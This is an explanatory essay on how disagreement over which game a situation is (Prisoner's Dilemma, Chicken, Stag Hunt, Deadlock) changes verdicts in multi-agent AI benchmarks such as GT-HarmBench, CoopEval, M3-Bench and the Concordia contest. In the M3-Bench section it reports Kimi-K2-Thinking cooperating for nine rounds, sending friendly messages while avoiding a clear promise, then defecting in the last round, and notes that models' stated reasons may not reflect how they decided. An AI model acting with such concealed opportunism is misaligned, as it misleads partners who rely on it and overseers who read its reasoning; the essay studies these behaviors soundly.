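# When people disagree about which game a situation is: what counts as correct AI behavior

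## What does it mean to say that a situation is a particular game?

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which the best choice for one party depends on what other parties choose. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the subject its first general form in 1944, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* entry, and economists, social scientists and biologists use it today. A game is a simplified model of an interaction. Well-known examples include the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken and the Stag Hunt.

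Researchers also use such models to test AI systems. They describe a situation to a system, treat the situation as one of the named games, and check whether the system makes the move they regard as correct in that game. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,535 such scenarios. In one, the AI system plays a defense minister who must either accept limits on autonomous weapons or speed up their deployment, while a rival state faces the same decision. The researchers specified how good each combination of choices would be for each side, and these payoffs make the scenario a Prisoner's Dilemma.

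A real minister gets no such list. One adviser may believe that the rival would happily stop if it could trust the other side to stop too, while another believes that the rival wants the weapons whatever anyone else does. The advisers are describing different games, and a move that is sensible in one can be foolish in the other. "This is a Prisoner's Dilemma" is therefore a claim about the situation that other people can reasonably reject.

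### The parts of a game

To specify a game, a modeler has to say who the players are, what options each has, how each ranks the possible outcomes, what each knows when choosing, and how often they meet.

Besides people, players can include bears, bees, firms and countries, all of which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions, since the theory applies to anything that we can usefully describe as choosing according to preferences. Payoffs are numbers that represent those preferences. In the simplest games, only their order matters: a player who assigns three outcomes 3, 2 and 1 has the same preferences as one who assigns them 7,326, 12.6 and minus a million. Their sizes matter when a player has to weigh probabilities. Payoffs should also reflect any concern a player has for what happens to the other side.

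In game theory, whether moves are simultaneous depends on what the players know, not when they act. Two firms move simultaneously if each commits to a marketing campaign without knowing the other's plan, even if one commits months earlier. Chess moves are sequential because each player sees the last move before making the next. Repetition also matters, because two parties who will never meet again face a different problem from two who must deal with each other every month, even if a single meeting looks the same.

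Real events do not come with these parts specified. In *The roles of stories in applying game theory*, Grüne-Yanoff and Schweinzer (2008) traced how one story became a model. In 1754 Jean-Jacques Rousseau described a hunting party that could catch a deer only if everyone stayed at their post, though a passing hare might tempt any hunter away. He did not say how many hunters there were, whether they could see each other, or whether they valued a share of the deer more than a hare. A well-known textbook by Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole turned the passage into a game by "filling in a few details": there are two hunters, they choose at the same time, a deer is worth 4 and a hare 1, and each hunter prefers half a deer to a hare.

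Grüne-Yanoff and Schweinzer object that these details matter. The preference for half a stag was at least implicit in Rousseau, but the textbook also leaves out reputation and later hunts, where the party might punish someone who ran after a hare last time. It also reduces the party to two hunters. Each of these decisions can affect what a hunter ought to do.

Such decisions are not necessarily mistakes. *Comments on the Interpretation of Game Theory* (Rubinstein, 1991) argues that a good game-theoretic model should capture the relevant factors as the decision makers perceive them, and need not reproduce the physical rules of the world. If that is right, an observer cannot always tell which game people are playing by watching what physically happens.

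### Two hospitals and a scarce drug

A shortage of medicine is a convenient example. Cisplatin and carboplatin are old, cheap chemotherapy drugs that doctors prescribe for up to a fifth of cancer patients. Greenwood (2026) reported in *Why There's a Shortage of Chemotherapy Drugs* that both have been in short supply since 2023, and that hospital pharmacists have had to call other facilities to find spare doses. A supply chief at the Mayo Clinic told Pharmacy Times (2025) that he used to see health systems as victims of their suppliers, but came to think their own behavior was a big part of the problem. *Game theory to enhance stock management of Personal Protective Equipment* traces the first game-theoretic model of medical stockpiles to 2008. In that model, each hospital picks the stockpile that minimizes its own expected costs, including the cost of borrowing and a penalty for running short.

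In a much simpler case, Hospital A and Hospital B each hold a small reserve of a scarce cancer drug. Each hospital's purchasing agent must decide tonight whether to share the reserve with the other hospital or keep it. Neither agent will know the other's decision when making their own, and they will face the choice only once. Sharing counts as cooperating, and keeping counts as defecting.

That settles everything except the payoffs. Each agent faces four possible outcomes, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry gives the usual letters for their payoffs. An agent gets T, the temptation, for keeping while the other shares; R, the reward, when both share; P, the punishment, when both keep; and S, the sucker's payoff, for sharing while the other keeps. Which game they are playing depends on how the agents rank these four payoffs. In the tables below, A's payoff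 comes first in each cell.

Suppose that each agent would most like to hold on to their own reserve and draw on the other hospital's as well. Failing that, they would rather both share than both keep, because a common stock gets both hospitals through a bad week. Worst of all is to give and get nothing back. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma:

| | B shares | B keeps |
|---|---|---|
| **A shares** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
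| **A keeps** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A best reply is the option that gives a player the most, given what the other player does. If B shares, A gets 3 by sharing and 5 by keeping. If B keeps, A gets 0 by sharing and 1 by keeping. Keeping is A's best reply either way, which makes it a dominant option, and the same is true for B. When both keep, neither agent can gain by changing only their own choice, so this is a Nash equilibrium. Each gets 1, although each would get 3 if both shared.

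Now suppose that neither reserve is large enough for a full course of treatment. If both agents keep, nobody at either hospital completes the treatment and the doses go to waste. An agent might then prefer even to give the reserve away for nothing, since that would at least get somebody treated. The rest of the ranking stays as it was, and the game becomes Chicken:

| | B shares | B keeps |
|---|---|---|
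| **A shares** | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
| **A keeps** | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |

Neither agent has a dominant option any more, because each does best by keeping if the other shares and sharing if the other keeps. There are two Nash equilibria in which neither agent randomizes. In each, one hospital shares and the other keeps, and each agent prefers the equilibrium in which its own hospital keeps.

Perhaps the agents want something else most of all. They may care about patients at both hospitals, or a jointly run stock may be so much more useful than two separate ones that neither agent would want to spoil it by holding back. Both sharing is then the best outcome for each, and the game is a Stag Hunt:

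| | B shares | B keeps |
|---|---|---|
| **A shares** | 5, 5 | 0, 3 |
| **A keeps** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Here the best reply is to do whatever the other agent does. It is an equilibrium for both agents to share, and also for both to keep, so the only reason to keep is doubt that the other agent will share. With these payoffs, A does better on average by sharing if the chance that B shares is above one in three. If R were 4 instead of 5, the ranking of the payoffs would be the same, but that chance would have to be above one in two. So a player who knows the name of the game may still not know what to do.

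Finally, sharing may simply be a bad arrangement. Moving the drug might ruin some of the doses, or each hospital might have patients halfway through treatment whom it cannot afford to interrupt. The agents would still accept a gift, but they would rather both keep than both share. This is Deadlock:

| | B shares | B keeps |
|---|---|---|
| **A shares** | 1, 1 | 0, 5 |
| **A keeps** | 5, 0 | 3, 3 |

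In Deadlock, keeping is dominant, as it is in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so an observer who saw only that both agents kept their reserves could not tell which game they were in. But in Deadlock, unlike in the Prisoner's Dilemma, both agents prefer this outcome to what they would have had by both sharing.

### One swap apart

Chicken, the Stag Hunt and Deadlock each differ from the Prisoner's Dilemma by a single exchange of neighboring ranks, made for both agents.

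| Game | Ranking, best to worst | Change from the Prisoner's Dilemma | What an observer would have to believe about each agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | T, R, P, S | none | |
| Chicken | T, R, S, P | bottom two | They would rather give for nothing than have both keep |
| Stag Hunt | R, T, P, S | top two | They would rather both share than take without giving |
| Deadlock | T, P, R, S | middle two | They would rather both keep than both share |

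A ranking of four outcomes has only three pairs of neighbors, so Chicken, the Stag Hunt and Deadlock are the only games that one swap of neighbors can produce from the Prisoner's Dilemma. Such a swap reverses just one of the six pairwise comparisons among the outcomes. If two people agree on five of the six comparisons for each agent and differ only on whether the agents would rather both share or both keep, one could call the situation a Prisoner's Dilemma and the other Deadlock. Disagreements can also be larger, since any two of Chicken, the Stag Hunt and Deadlock differ from each other in two comparisons.

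It is easy to misjudge how someone else ranks two outcomes. In *Game theory analysis when playing the wrong game*, Zwillinger and San Clemente (2023) ask readers whether they could list a best friend's four favorite desserts in order and be sure they hadn't switched the second and third. They studied players who make one such error about an opponent's ranking. In their simplest version, the error did not affect the mistaken player's payoff in 44 of the 78 games they examined, so a mistake about the game does not always hurt the player who makes it.

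People can misidentify a game by being wrong about only one player's ranking. If Hospital A's agent has the Prisoner's Dilemma ranking and Hospital B's has the Stag Hunt ranking, the situation is neither game. A will keep regardless of what B does, and B will keep too if it knows this. Most situations with unequal parties are probably like this, and the familiar names do not fit them well.

### How many games there are

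The number 78 is a count of all the games that two players with two options each can play, if neither player is indifferent between any two outcomes. Other, also correct, counts of what looks like the same thing give 144 or 576.

Each player can rank four outcomes in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways, so there are 24 × 24 = 576 pairs of rankings, as *Visualizing 2x2 Normal-Form Games* (2024) sets out. Many of these pairs are the same game in a different layout. Listing "keep" above "share" in a payoff table doesn't change the game, and neither does reordering the columns. Each game therefore appears four times among the 576, which leaves 144. Twelve of these are symmetric, meaning that both players are in the same position. The other 132 form 66 pairs in which the two games differ only in which player is A and which is B. If each pair counts as one game, the total is 66 + 12 = 78, as *Equilibrium-Invariant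 Embedding, Metric Space, and Fundamental Set of 2×2 Normal-Form Games* (2023) gives it.

The more useful count depends on the purpose. If A is a large teaching hospital and B is a rural clinic, it matters which player is which, so 144 is the better number. Researchers sometimes confuse the two counts. Cobben and colleagues credit 144 to a 1966 classification by Anatol Rapoport and Melvin Guyer, but Zwillinger and San Clemente correctly cite that work for 78.

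Allowing ties between payoffs makes the collection much bigger. There are then 726 games, even if we treat games as the same when they differ only in the order of the options or players. Fudenberg and Tirole's hunting example includes a tie, since a hunter who goes after the hare gets 1 whatever the other hunter does.

Grouping games by best replies alone also makes the collection smaller. Each player compares the two options twice, once for the case where the other shares and once for the case where the other keeps. Each of these four comparisons can favor one option, favor the other, or be a tie, which gives 81 classes. *Visualizing 2x2 Normal-Form Games* reduces them to 15 by ignoring the order of options and players. The Prisoner's Dilemma and Deadlock fall into the same class because keeping is always the best reply in both. This grouping may be enough for someone who only wants to predict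 what the agents will do, but someone who wants to know whether the agents have wasted an opportunity needs to distinguish the two games.

Some well-known games are also unusual in how many equilibria they have. *TMGBench* (2024), a set of strategic-reasoning tests for language models, draws on the classification into 144 games. It reports that 108 of them have exactly one Nash equilibrium, 18 have two and 18 have none, leaving out equilibria in which players choose at random. Chicken and the Stag Hunt are among the 18 with two. A game with none is like a chase in which the pursuer wants to pick the same bridge as the fugitive and the fugitive wants to pick a different one. Whatever they choose, one of them will wish they had chosen differently.

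All these counts concern payoff tables, but people who agree on the whole table can still disagree about the game, because a table leaves out who moves first and what each player can see. In the Chicken table, if A could lock the reserve away while B watched, B's best reply would be to share, and A would get 5. In the Stag Hunt table, if A could share first and in the open, B would do best to share as well, which would remove the doubt that makes the game difficult. In *Drug shortage management*, a study based on interviews in Michigan, Chen, Goold and colleagues (2021) noted that hospitals in the same region may not even know which shortages their neighbors are facing. An agent in that position may be unable to tell which table applies.

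### From a reading to a verdict

An evaluation has to end with a verdict, a statement that a given behavior was correct or incorrect. To reach it, evaluators need a ground truth, the answer against which they score the system. In an arithmetic test the ground truth is just the sum, but in a test of strategic behavior somebody has to construct it from two components.

A verdict depends on a reading and a standard of correctness. A reading is a judge's claim about which game the situation is, and the judge may be a person or a language model. The standard is the rule that leads from the reading to the verdict. Suppose a judge reads the hospital case as a Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs given above. If the standard is greatest joint welfare, sharing is correct, because the payoffs total 6 when both agents share, 5 when only one shares and 2 when both keep. If the standard is best reply,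 keeping is correct. Keeping is also correct if the standard is to maximize one's worst possible result, since an agent who keeps gets at least 1 and an agent who shares may get 0.

Game theory does not determine which of these standards to use. It offers what Grüne-Yanoff and Schweinzer call a menu of solution concepts, and the modeler needs reasons from outside the mathematics to pick one. One of their examples comes from the economist Reinhard Selten, who in 1978 imagined a chain store facing a series of possible competitors, one in each of several towns. If the store reasons backward from the last town, it should never start a price war, because each war costs more than putting up with the competitor. Selten accepted this logic, but wrote that in the store's place he would fight the early competitors to scare off the later ones, and that he had never met anyone who said they would do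 otherwise. So people can agree on every part of a game and still disagree about the right way to play it.

Cobben and colleagues chose joint welfare as their main standard. They define accuracy as the share of cases in which AI systems choose the outcome with the highest total payoff, and their headline result, that the systems fail to choose the socially beneficial action in 39 percent of cases, depends on that choice of standard. In the defense minister's case, Claude Opus 4.5 chose to limit the weapons, which was correct by the joint welfare standard, while Grok 4.1 Fast chose to accelerate, which was correct by the best reply standard. Cobben and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy measured by Nash equilibrium differs from their welfare measures in the Prisoner's Dilemma and in Chicken.

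Researchers can at least announce a standard in advance and apply it to every case. A reading of a situation as a particular game is harder to fix, because it is supposed to be true of that situation. Cobben and colleagues had a language model sort a catalog of AI risks into six games and let it assign more than one game to each risk. The model identified 604 risks that involved strategic interaction and matched each with three games on average.

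Suppose an AI system acting as purchasing agent for Hospital A keeps the reserve, and Hospital B's agent does the same. Two experienced pharmacists review the decision and agree that the agents should do what is best for the two hospitals together. One thinks both hospitals would have preferred to share, reads the case as a Prisoner's Dilemma, and marks the system's choice as incorrect. The other thinks moving the drug would not have been worth it, reads the case as Deadlock, and marks the same choice as correct. What score should the system get?

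## How do current multi-agent evaluations decide what the right answer is?

The two pharmacists could disagree because nobody had told them how the purchasing agents ranked the outcomes. Designers of multi-agent evaluations can prevent this by choosing the game, which determines the correct answer, before any AI system sees the test. Cobben and colleagues did this for GT-HarmBench and documented each step, so readers can see what happened to the other interpretations.

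### From one risk to several scenarios

OpenAI's GPT-5.1 sorted risks from the MIT AI Risk Repository into six games. It read all 1,612 usable entries and classified 604 as strategic. Its instructions for those 604 were to "be generous about game fit: multiple games may fit simultaneously," so it assigned an average of about three games per risk, or 1,816 risk-game pairs in total.

Cobben and colleagues take this as a sign that real risks are often strategically ambiguous. That is probably right, but the figure of three comes from a single model and depends on the prompt. A stricter prompt would presumably have produced a lower figure. A lenient reader can see several games in most of these risks, but careful readers might still agree about them.

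The six games include the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken and the Stag Hunt. In the Battle of the Sexes, both players want to make the same choice but each prefers a different one, like two firms that each want their own design to become the common standard. In Coordination, the players also want to match but don't care which option they match on. In No Conflict, one option is best for both players whatever the other does. Cobben and colleagues included it only as a sanity check.

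Deadlock is not on the list. Cobben and colleagues treat it as a less-studied variation on the Prisoner's Dilemma, although they note that it contains no dilemma about cooperating. So the pharmacist who thought both hospitals were better off keeping their drugs could not have expressed that view in this scheme.

GPT-5.1 then wrote a separate scenario for each of the 1,816 pairs, using a prompt that specified how the players had to rank the outcomes in the chosen game. It wrote a first-person story for each player, named the two options, and assigned payoffs between −10 and 10. A risk that had matched three games therefore became three scenarios, each with its own payoffs.

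Finally, GPT-5.1 graded its own scenarios from 0 to 10, once for realism and once for how clearly they fit the intended game. To score well on fit, a scenario had to be impossible for readers to confuse with a different game. Cobben and colleagues kept the 1,535 scenarios that scored at least 8 on both scales, and these make up the benchmark.

This filter removed about 2 percent of the Prisoner's Dilemmas and 35 percent of the Stag Hunts. Perhaps GPT-5.1 was worse at writing Stag Hunts, or perhaps a Stag Hunt is easier to mistake for something else. If the second explanation is right, the filter discarded the scenarios that would have been most useful for studying disagreement.

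### What the two annotators agreed on

To check the finished scenarios, two members of the research team read 30 of them, five for each game, and independently named the game. They saw the stories but not the payoff numbers. They gave the same answer for 26 of the 30, or 86.7 percent. Some of that agreement could be luck, since two people choosing at random among six labels would agree about one time in six. Cobben and colleagues therefore report Cohen's kappa, which measures how far agreement exceeds chance:

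kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.867 − 0.167) / (1 − 0.167) = 0.84

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, so 0.84 is high, though 30 scenarios is a small sample. Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, could recognize the games too, naming the intended one 97 percent of the time.

But the stories make this easy. In one, a psychiatrist running a drug trial must decide whether to explain every risk to patients or hurry them into signing, and a colleague at a partner hospital faces the same decision. The psychiatrist ranks the outcomes for the reader. The most tempting is to hurry patients while the colleague explains the risks, followed by both explaining them, then both hurrying, and the worst is to be the only one who explains them. This is the T, R, P, S ranking that defines a Prisoner's Dilemma,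 so anyone who knows the definition can label the story.

A different psychiatrist might care most that patients at both hospitals give proper consent, and would then rank both staying strict as the best outcome. If the colleague felt the same way, the situation would be a Stag Hunt. The annotators had no reason to disagree about this, because the story had already specified what the psychiatrist wanted. Their kappa is good evidence that readers can recognize the games in the finished texts, but not that the underlying risk fits only one game. To test that, researchers would have to show annotators the original catalog entry, without the added payoffs, and ask which game it is.

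### Scoring by total payoff

In the main test, each AI system reads the story from both sides and chooses for each player separately, so in effect it plays against itself. Cobben and colleagues mainly judge the resulting outcome by its total payoff, but they also tried two other measures of welfare. One is the payoff of whichever player does worse. The other multiplies the two players' gains, each measured from the lowest payoff that player could get.

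The same outcomes rank highest on all three measures in 90 percent of the scenarios, and the exceptions are all games of Chicken. In the hospital version, each hospital gets 3 if both share. If only one shares, it gets 1 and the other gets 5. The total is 6 either way, so the two outcomes tie on that measure, but sharing by both gives the worse-off hospital more (3 rather than 1) and yields a higher product (9 rather than 5). If T, the payoff for keeping while the other hospital shares, were 6 instead of 5, the game would still be Chicken, but the total would be highest when only one hospital shared.

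A third of the Chicken scenarios in GT-HarmBench have this kind of tie. In another 6 percent, the one-sided outcome has the highest total. The correct answer in Chicken therefore depends on numbers that GPT-5.1 made up. To test how much this mattered, Cobben and colleagues redrew the payoffs 1,000 times, keeping their order. The best outcome in Chicken changed in 67 percent of the draws, and the systems' overall scores fell by 8 points on average, though their ranking hardly changed.

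In the Prisoner's Dilemma the best outcome never changed, but for this game the researchers allowed only draws in which two cooperators get more in total than a defector and a cooperator do. The ranking T > R > P > S doesn't guarantee this. In the hospital Prisoner's Dilemma, raising T from 5 to 7 would preserve the ranking, but the total payoff would then be highest when one hospital exploits the other.

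The results vary a lot by game:

| Game | Scenarios written | Scenarios kept | Cases in which systems reached the highest total payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 501 | 490 | 47% |
| Chicken | 386 | 379 | 77% |
| Stag Hunt | 485 | 317 | 57% |
| Coordination | 258 | 180 | 80% |
| Battle of the Sexes | 149 | 141 | 47% |
| No Conflict | 37 | 28 | 100% |

The last column averages the results of 15 systems, which vary widely. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Claude Opus 4.5 reached mutual cooperation 98 percent of the time and Grok 4.1 Fast 2 percent. A system that tends to cooperate also scores higher when it plays against itself. When Cobben and colleagues combined the choices of different systems, Claude Opus 4.5's score in the Prisoner's Dilemma dropped by 44 points because many of its partners defected.

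### How the mix of games affects the ranking

A benchmark's overall score is an average over its items, so it depends on how many items of each kind there are. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash both score 0.63 overall on GT-HarmBench, but GPT-5.2 scores 0.59 on the Prisoner's Dilemmas and 0.31 on the Stag Hunts, while Gemini 3 Flash scores 0.18 and 0.85.

Suppose a benchmark contained only these two games, and let p be the share of Prisoner's Dilemmas. The two systems tie when

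0.59p + 0.31(1 − p) = 0.18p + 0.85(1 − p)

which gives p = 0.54/0.95, or about 57 percent. With more Prisoner's Dilemmas than that GPT-5.2 ranks higher, and with fewer Gemini 3 Flash does.

| Mix of the two games | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| 51% Prisoner's Dilemmas (before the filter) | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| 57% Prisoner's Dilemmas | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| 61% Prisoner's Dilemmas (after the filter) | 0.48 | 0.44 |

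The filter happened to move the mix across this point. If the systems would have scored the same on the discarded scenarios as on the remaining ones, then a filter meant to improve quality also determined which system scored higher on these two games. The ranking also depends on the standard, since Gemini 3 Flash leads in both games when the score is the share of Nash equilibria.

The Prisoner's Dilemmas and the Stag Hunts are different texts, so the calculation shows only that a ranking depends on which items a benchmark contains. It doesn't show what would happen if someone relabeled a single text. Changing the label on one of these texts from Prisoner's Dilemma to Stag Hunt wouldn't change the verdict, because mutual cooperation has the highest total payoff in both games.

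Still, the mix of games depends on how the risks were interpreted. GPT-5.1 matched 501 risks with the Prisoner's Dilemma and 485 with the Stag Hunt because it interpreted them generously. A modeler who tended to see risks as arms races would have built a benchmark with more Prisoner's Dilemmas, which would have favored GPT-5.2.

### The same payoffs with and without a story

Cobben and colleagues also tested whether presentation affects the systems' choices. They presented each scenario to 14 systems as a story, as a story with the payoff numbers added, and as a bare payoff table with options called A and B. Adding the numbers to the story lowered the share of outcomes with the highest total payoff by 10.6 percentage points in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken, and raised the share of Nash equilibria by 7.7 points.

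Removing the story had a much larger effect. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation fell from 98 percent to zero for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 75 percent to zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Without the story, the systems chose the equilibrium, mutual defection, in 91 percent of Prisoner's Dilemmas on average.

If the payoffs define the game, all three versions were the same game and had the same correct answer. Cobben and colleagues suggest that visible payoffs make the systems reason in a more self-interested way. Alternatively, the stories may contain things worth caring about that the numbers leave out, such as the patients in the drug trial. A system that gives weight to those patients ranks the outcomes differently from the payoff table, so for that system the situation may not be a Prisoner's Dilemma. Claude Sonnet 4.5 named the intended game correctly 91 percent of the time, but that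 doesn't show whether it adopts the writer's ranking when it makes a choice.

Some of the messages that Cobben and colleagues added to the scenarios also had different effects in different games. In one test, they told each player that the other had signed a binding contract to cooperate. This is a reason to cooperate in a Stag Hunt but a reason to defect in Chicken, where a player does best by going straight when the other swerves. The systems often defected in Chicken, and because both players had received the same message, the share of mutual crashes rose from 6 to 38 percent. Anyone using such a message to improve an AI system's behavior therefore needs to know which game the system is in.

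### Payoffs alone

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives six language models the payoffs of a game without a story and tells each model to maximize its own points. The first of the four games is the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the second, three players decide whether to pay into a common pot. In the third, a game of trust, one player decides whether to invest and the other whether to share the returns. In the fourth, two players each name a price, and whoever names the lower one gains at the other's expense.

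Tewolde and colleagues tell the models what to want, which leaves very little room for different readings of the game. They point out that they have to assume that payoffs capture everything an agent cares about, since otherwise the games would not be real dilemmas. Their instructions make this assumption as close to true as a prompt can.

Five of the six models then defected nearly all the time. Only GPT-4o, the oldest, still cooperated about half the time in most of the games. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 were among the defectors, although they reached mutual cooperation in 75 and 59 percent of GT-HarmBench's Prisoner's Dilemma stories. The two benchmarks therefore give quite different impressions of how cooperative these models are.

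Tewolde and colleagues don't count a defection as a wrong answer. They hold that how well an agent plays games like these can only be measured by comparing it with a population of other agents. So they report a model's average payoff against all the others, and its payoff after a simulated process in which successful models become more common.

Tewolde and colleagues mainly study arrangements that could make cooperation worthwhile even for a selfish player. The simplest is to repeat the game. Suppose each round has a probability δ of being followed by another, and both players cooperate until somebody defects, then defect forever. In their Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player a payoff of 2 per round, mutual defection gives each 1, and defecting on a cooperator gives the defector 3. Continuing to cooperate is worth 2/(1 − δ), and defecting now is worth 3 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating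 is at least as good when δ is 1/2 or more, and they set it at 0.8.

They also tested reputations, a mediator that players can let decide for them, and contracts under which players pay each other for certain actions. They proved that each arrangement can support cooperation in equilibrium, though constant defection remains an equilibrium. On a scale where 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates, the models averaged 0.07 with no arrangement, 0.32 with the better version of reputation, 0.59 with repetition, 0.70 with a mediator and 0.80 with contracts.

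The payoff table for a single round was the same at 0.07 and at 0.59, and only the prospect of further rounds with the same partner had changed.

### Cooperating until the last round

*M3-BENCH* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses 24 established games, from a single Prisoner's Dilemma to poker and games with hidden traitors. It tests 11 language models and 50 people, and gives each player three scores. Fixed rules score the player's actions, such as how often it cooperates or retaliates. An LLM judge gives the other two scores, one for the reasons the player gives and one for the messages it sends. The scores can differ widely. On the hardest group of games, GPT-5 pro averaged 92 out of 100 for its reasoning and 67 for its communication.

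In one match, Kimi-K2-Thinking and GPT-5.1 played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, and both knew there would be ten. Kimi cooperated for nine rounds and defected in the last. Its behavior score was at least 93 in each of the first nine rounds and 12 in the last. Its stated reasons became more self-interested before its behavior changed. The judge rated their self-interest at 34 in the first three rounds, 63 in the next six and 94 in the last. Kimi sent friendly messages throughout but avoided any clear promise about what it would do at the end.

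Xie and colleagues regard Kimi's defection in the last round as opportunism that a simple count of cooperative moves would have hidden. Anyone planning to rely on Kimi would want to know about it. But defecting in the last round is also the best reply, since the other player has no later round in which to punish it. The same logic applies to Reinhard Selten's chain store. The scores for reasoning and communication help explain why Kimi defected, but a judge still needs a standard of correctness to say whether it should have.

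A record of a player's reasons might also reveal which game the player thought it was in. Xie and colleagues have their judge rate such things as motives, beliefs about the opponent and how far ahead the player looks. They caution that a model's stated reasons may not reflect how it reached its decision, and the same caution would apply to inferring from those reasons which game it thought it was in.

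### Sorting strategies in advance

The Concordia contest, held at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2024, kept more of the complexity of real situations. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*. Agents act in a simulated world by writing what they want to do, and a game master works out what happens. They may haggle over fruit, agree on a pub, organize a strike, negotiate an alliance between villages, or compete on a reality show that includes the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken and the Stag Hunt.

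Contestants built their agents without knowing which situations or partners the final test would contain, so an agent had to work out what cooperation would mean in each new setting. The designers already knew, because they had divided the possible strategies into cooperative and non-cooperative ones. They took the idea from the economist Thomas Schelling, who had simplified complicated group situations into choices between two options.

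Smith and colleagues give a good reason for this. Judging an outcome by total welfare requires comparing how much it matters to different people, and philosophers and economists have long disagreed about whether that is possible. Designers who know in advance which behavior is cooperative can avoid the comparison by counting how many agents cooperate. In the contest itself, Smith and colleagues scored each agent on its own returns, in situations built so that an agent could do well only by finding gains for both sides.

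However, classifying choices as cooperative or non-cooperative is itself a matter of interpretation. In the strike scenario, workers can strike together for higher wages or keep working and earn money while others strike. Striking is the cooperative choice if the players are the workers. But someone who also counted the boss as a player might describe the strike as a conflict between two sides and a wage agreement as the cooperative outcome.

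There were 197 participants, and 25 teams submitted agents. The agents averaged 0.43 on a scale where 0 is the lowest possible score and 1 is the highest, and only five did clearly better than a simple baseline agent. The agents had particular trouble in situations that the designers expected to require persuasion, negotiation or enforcing norms. All of them ran on Gemma 2, a small model from 2024, so these scores are weak evidence of what current systems can do.

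The rankings also depended on which agents played together, even though the designers had fixed what counted as cooperation. The agent that led the main evaluation came last when the organizers made the six finalists play each other, and the agent that had placed fourth won.

### The case for fixing the game

There are strong reasons to fix the payoffs in a test. If a system makes a bad move when the payoffs are open, it may have misunderstood the situation, or understood it and chosen badly. Fixed payoffs make the first explanation much less likely. Xie and colleagues make a similar argument against relying only on open-ended simulations, where so many things happen at once that it is hard to tell what caused a failure. They add that well-known games come with established predictions and decades of data on how people play them.

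Fixed games also make comparisons possible, because every system faces the same problem and researchers can change one thing, such as the story or the number of rounds, while holding the rest constant. The finding that Claude Opus 4.5 stops cooperating when the story is removed would mean much less if the payoffs might have changed too. Cobben and colleagues say that richer games are too numerous to cover systematically, and that it is worth knowing if systems fail even in a simple, clearly described game.

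It is less clear how far the results carry over to unsimplified situations. Cobben and colleagues accept that repeated games and games with private information are different, but they expect their findings to hold for games with more players or unequal players. They write that a regulator and a firm have unequal power but face the same underlying problem of whether to cooperate without knowing what the other will do. That may be true of some regulators, but another expert could say that it is a different game because a regulator moves second, can impose fines and will deal with the firm for years.

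Familiar games are also risky to test with, because a system could give the standard answer to a named game without being able to work out what to do when the name is missing. Tewolde and colleagues found that their models did best in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and they suspect this may be because the game is simple or because the models had seen so much about it in training.

A system acting for a hospital would first have to find out whether the other hospital can use the drug, whether the doses would survive the journey, and whether the two hospitals will need each other again next month. It might have to ask, or act before anyone can answer. GT-HarmBench, CoopEval and M3-Bench test what a system does once the payoffs are fixed. In the Concordia contest, agents do have to work out what kind of situation they are in, but the organizers score them as if only one conclusion could be right.

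## When does the choice of game change which behavior is correct?

Whether a disagreement about the game changes the verdict depends on the standard of correctness. The two pharmacists who reviewed Hospital A's decision to keep its reserve both judged it by joint welfare, and they gave opposite verdicts because one saw a Prisoner's Dilemma and the other saw Deadlock. If they had asked whether keeping the reserve was A's best reply, both would have marked it correct, and they might never have found out that they saw different games.

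### Four games and three standards

With the payoffs given earlier for the hospital case, the verdicts are:

| Game | Best reply | Joint welfare | Best worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Keep | Share | Keep |
| Chicken | Do the opposite of the other agent | Tie between both sharing and only one sharing | Share |
| Stag Hunt | Do the same as the other agent | Share | Keep |
| Deadlock | Keep | Keep | Keep |

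In the payoff tables given earlier, the best reply depends only on whether R or T is larger if B shares, and on whether S or P is larger if B keeps.

For joint welfare, add up the two payoffs in each outcome:

| Game | Both share | Only one shares | Both keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| Chicken | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Stag Hunt | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| Deadlock | 2 | 5 | 6 |

Each total depends on both players' choices, and A controls only one of them. With these payoffs that makes little difference, because A's choice in the best outcome also gives the highest total A can reach whatever B does. But if sharing while B keeps left A with −3 instead of 0 in the Stag Hunt, A would lower the total by sharing in that case.

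Comparing the worst cases is simpler. In all four games, A does worst when B keeps, whether A shares or keeps. A then gets S for sharing and P for keeping, and P is better in every game except Chicken.

### Which disagreements change the verdict

Each standard depends on only some of the comparisons that define a game. The pharmacists disagreed about whether the agents would rather both share or both keep (R versus P). Finding a best reply or the best worst case doesn't require that comparison, but judging by joint welfare does, so their disagreement changed the verdict under that standard.

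By contrast, a dispute over whether the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma or a Stag Hunt changes A's best reply to a partner who shares, but not which behavior a welfare standard counts as correct. The welfare verdict would also stay the same for the stories in GT-HarmBench. But if someone reads the case as Deadlock, the verdict depends on which reading is right.

The best-reply standard is more sensitive to the choice of game than the worst-case or joint-welfare standards. The four games form six pairs, and the best-reply rule is the same across only one of them, the Prisoner's Dilemma and Deadlock. The worst-case verdict is the same across three pairs. The joint-welfare verdict is also the same across three, provided that evaluators accept mutual sharing as a correct answer when it ties in Chicken.

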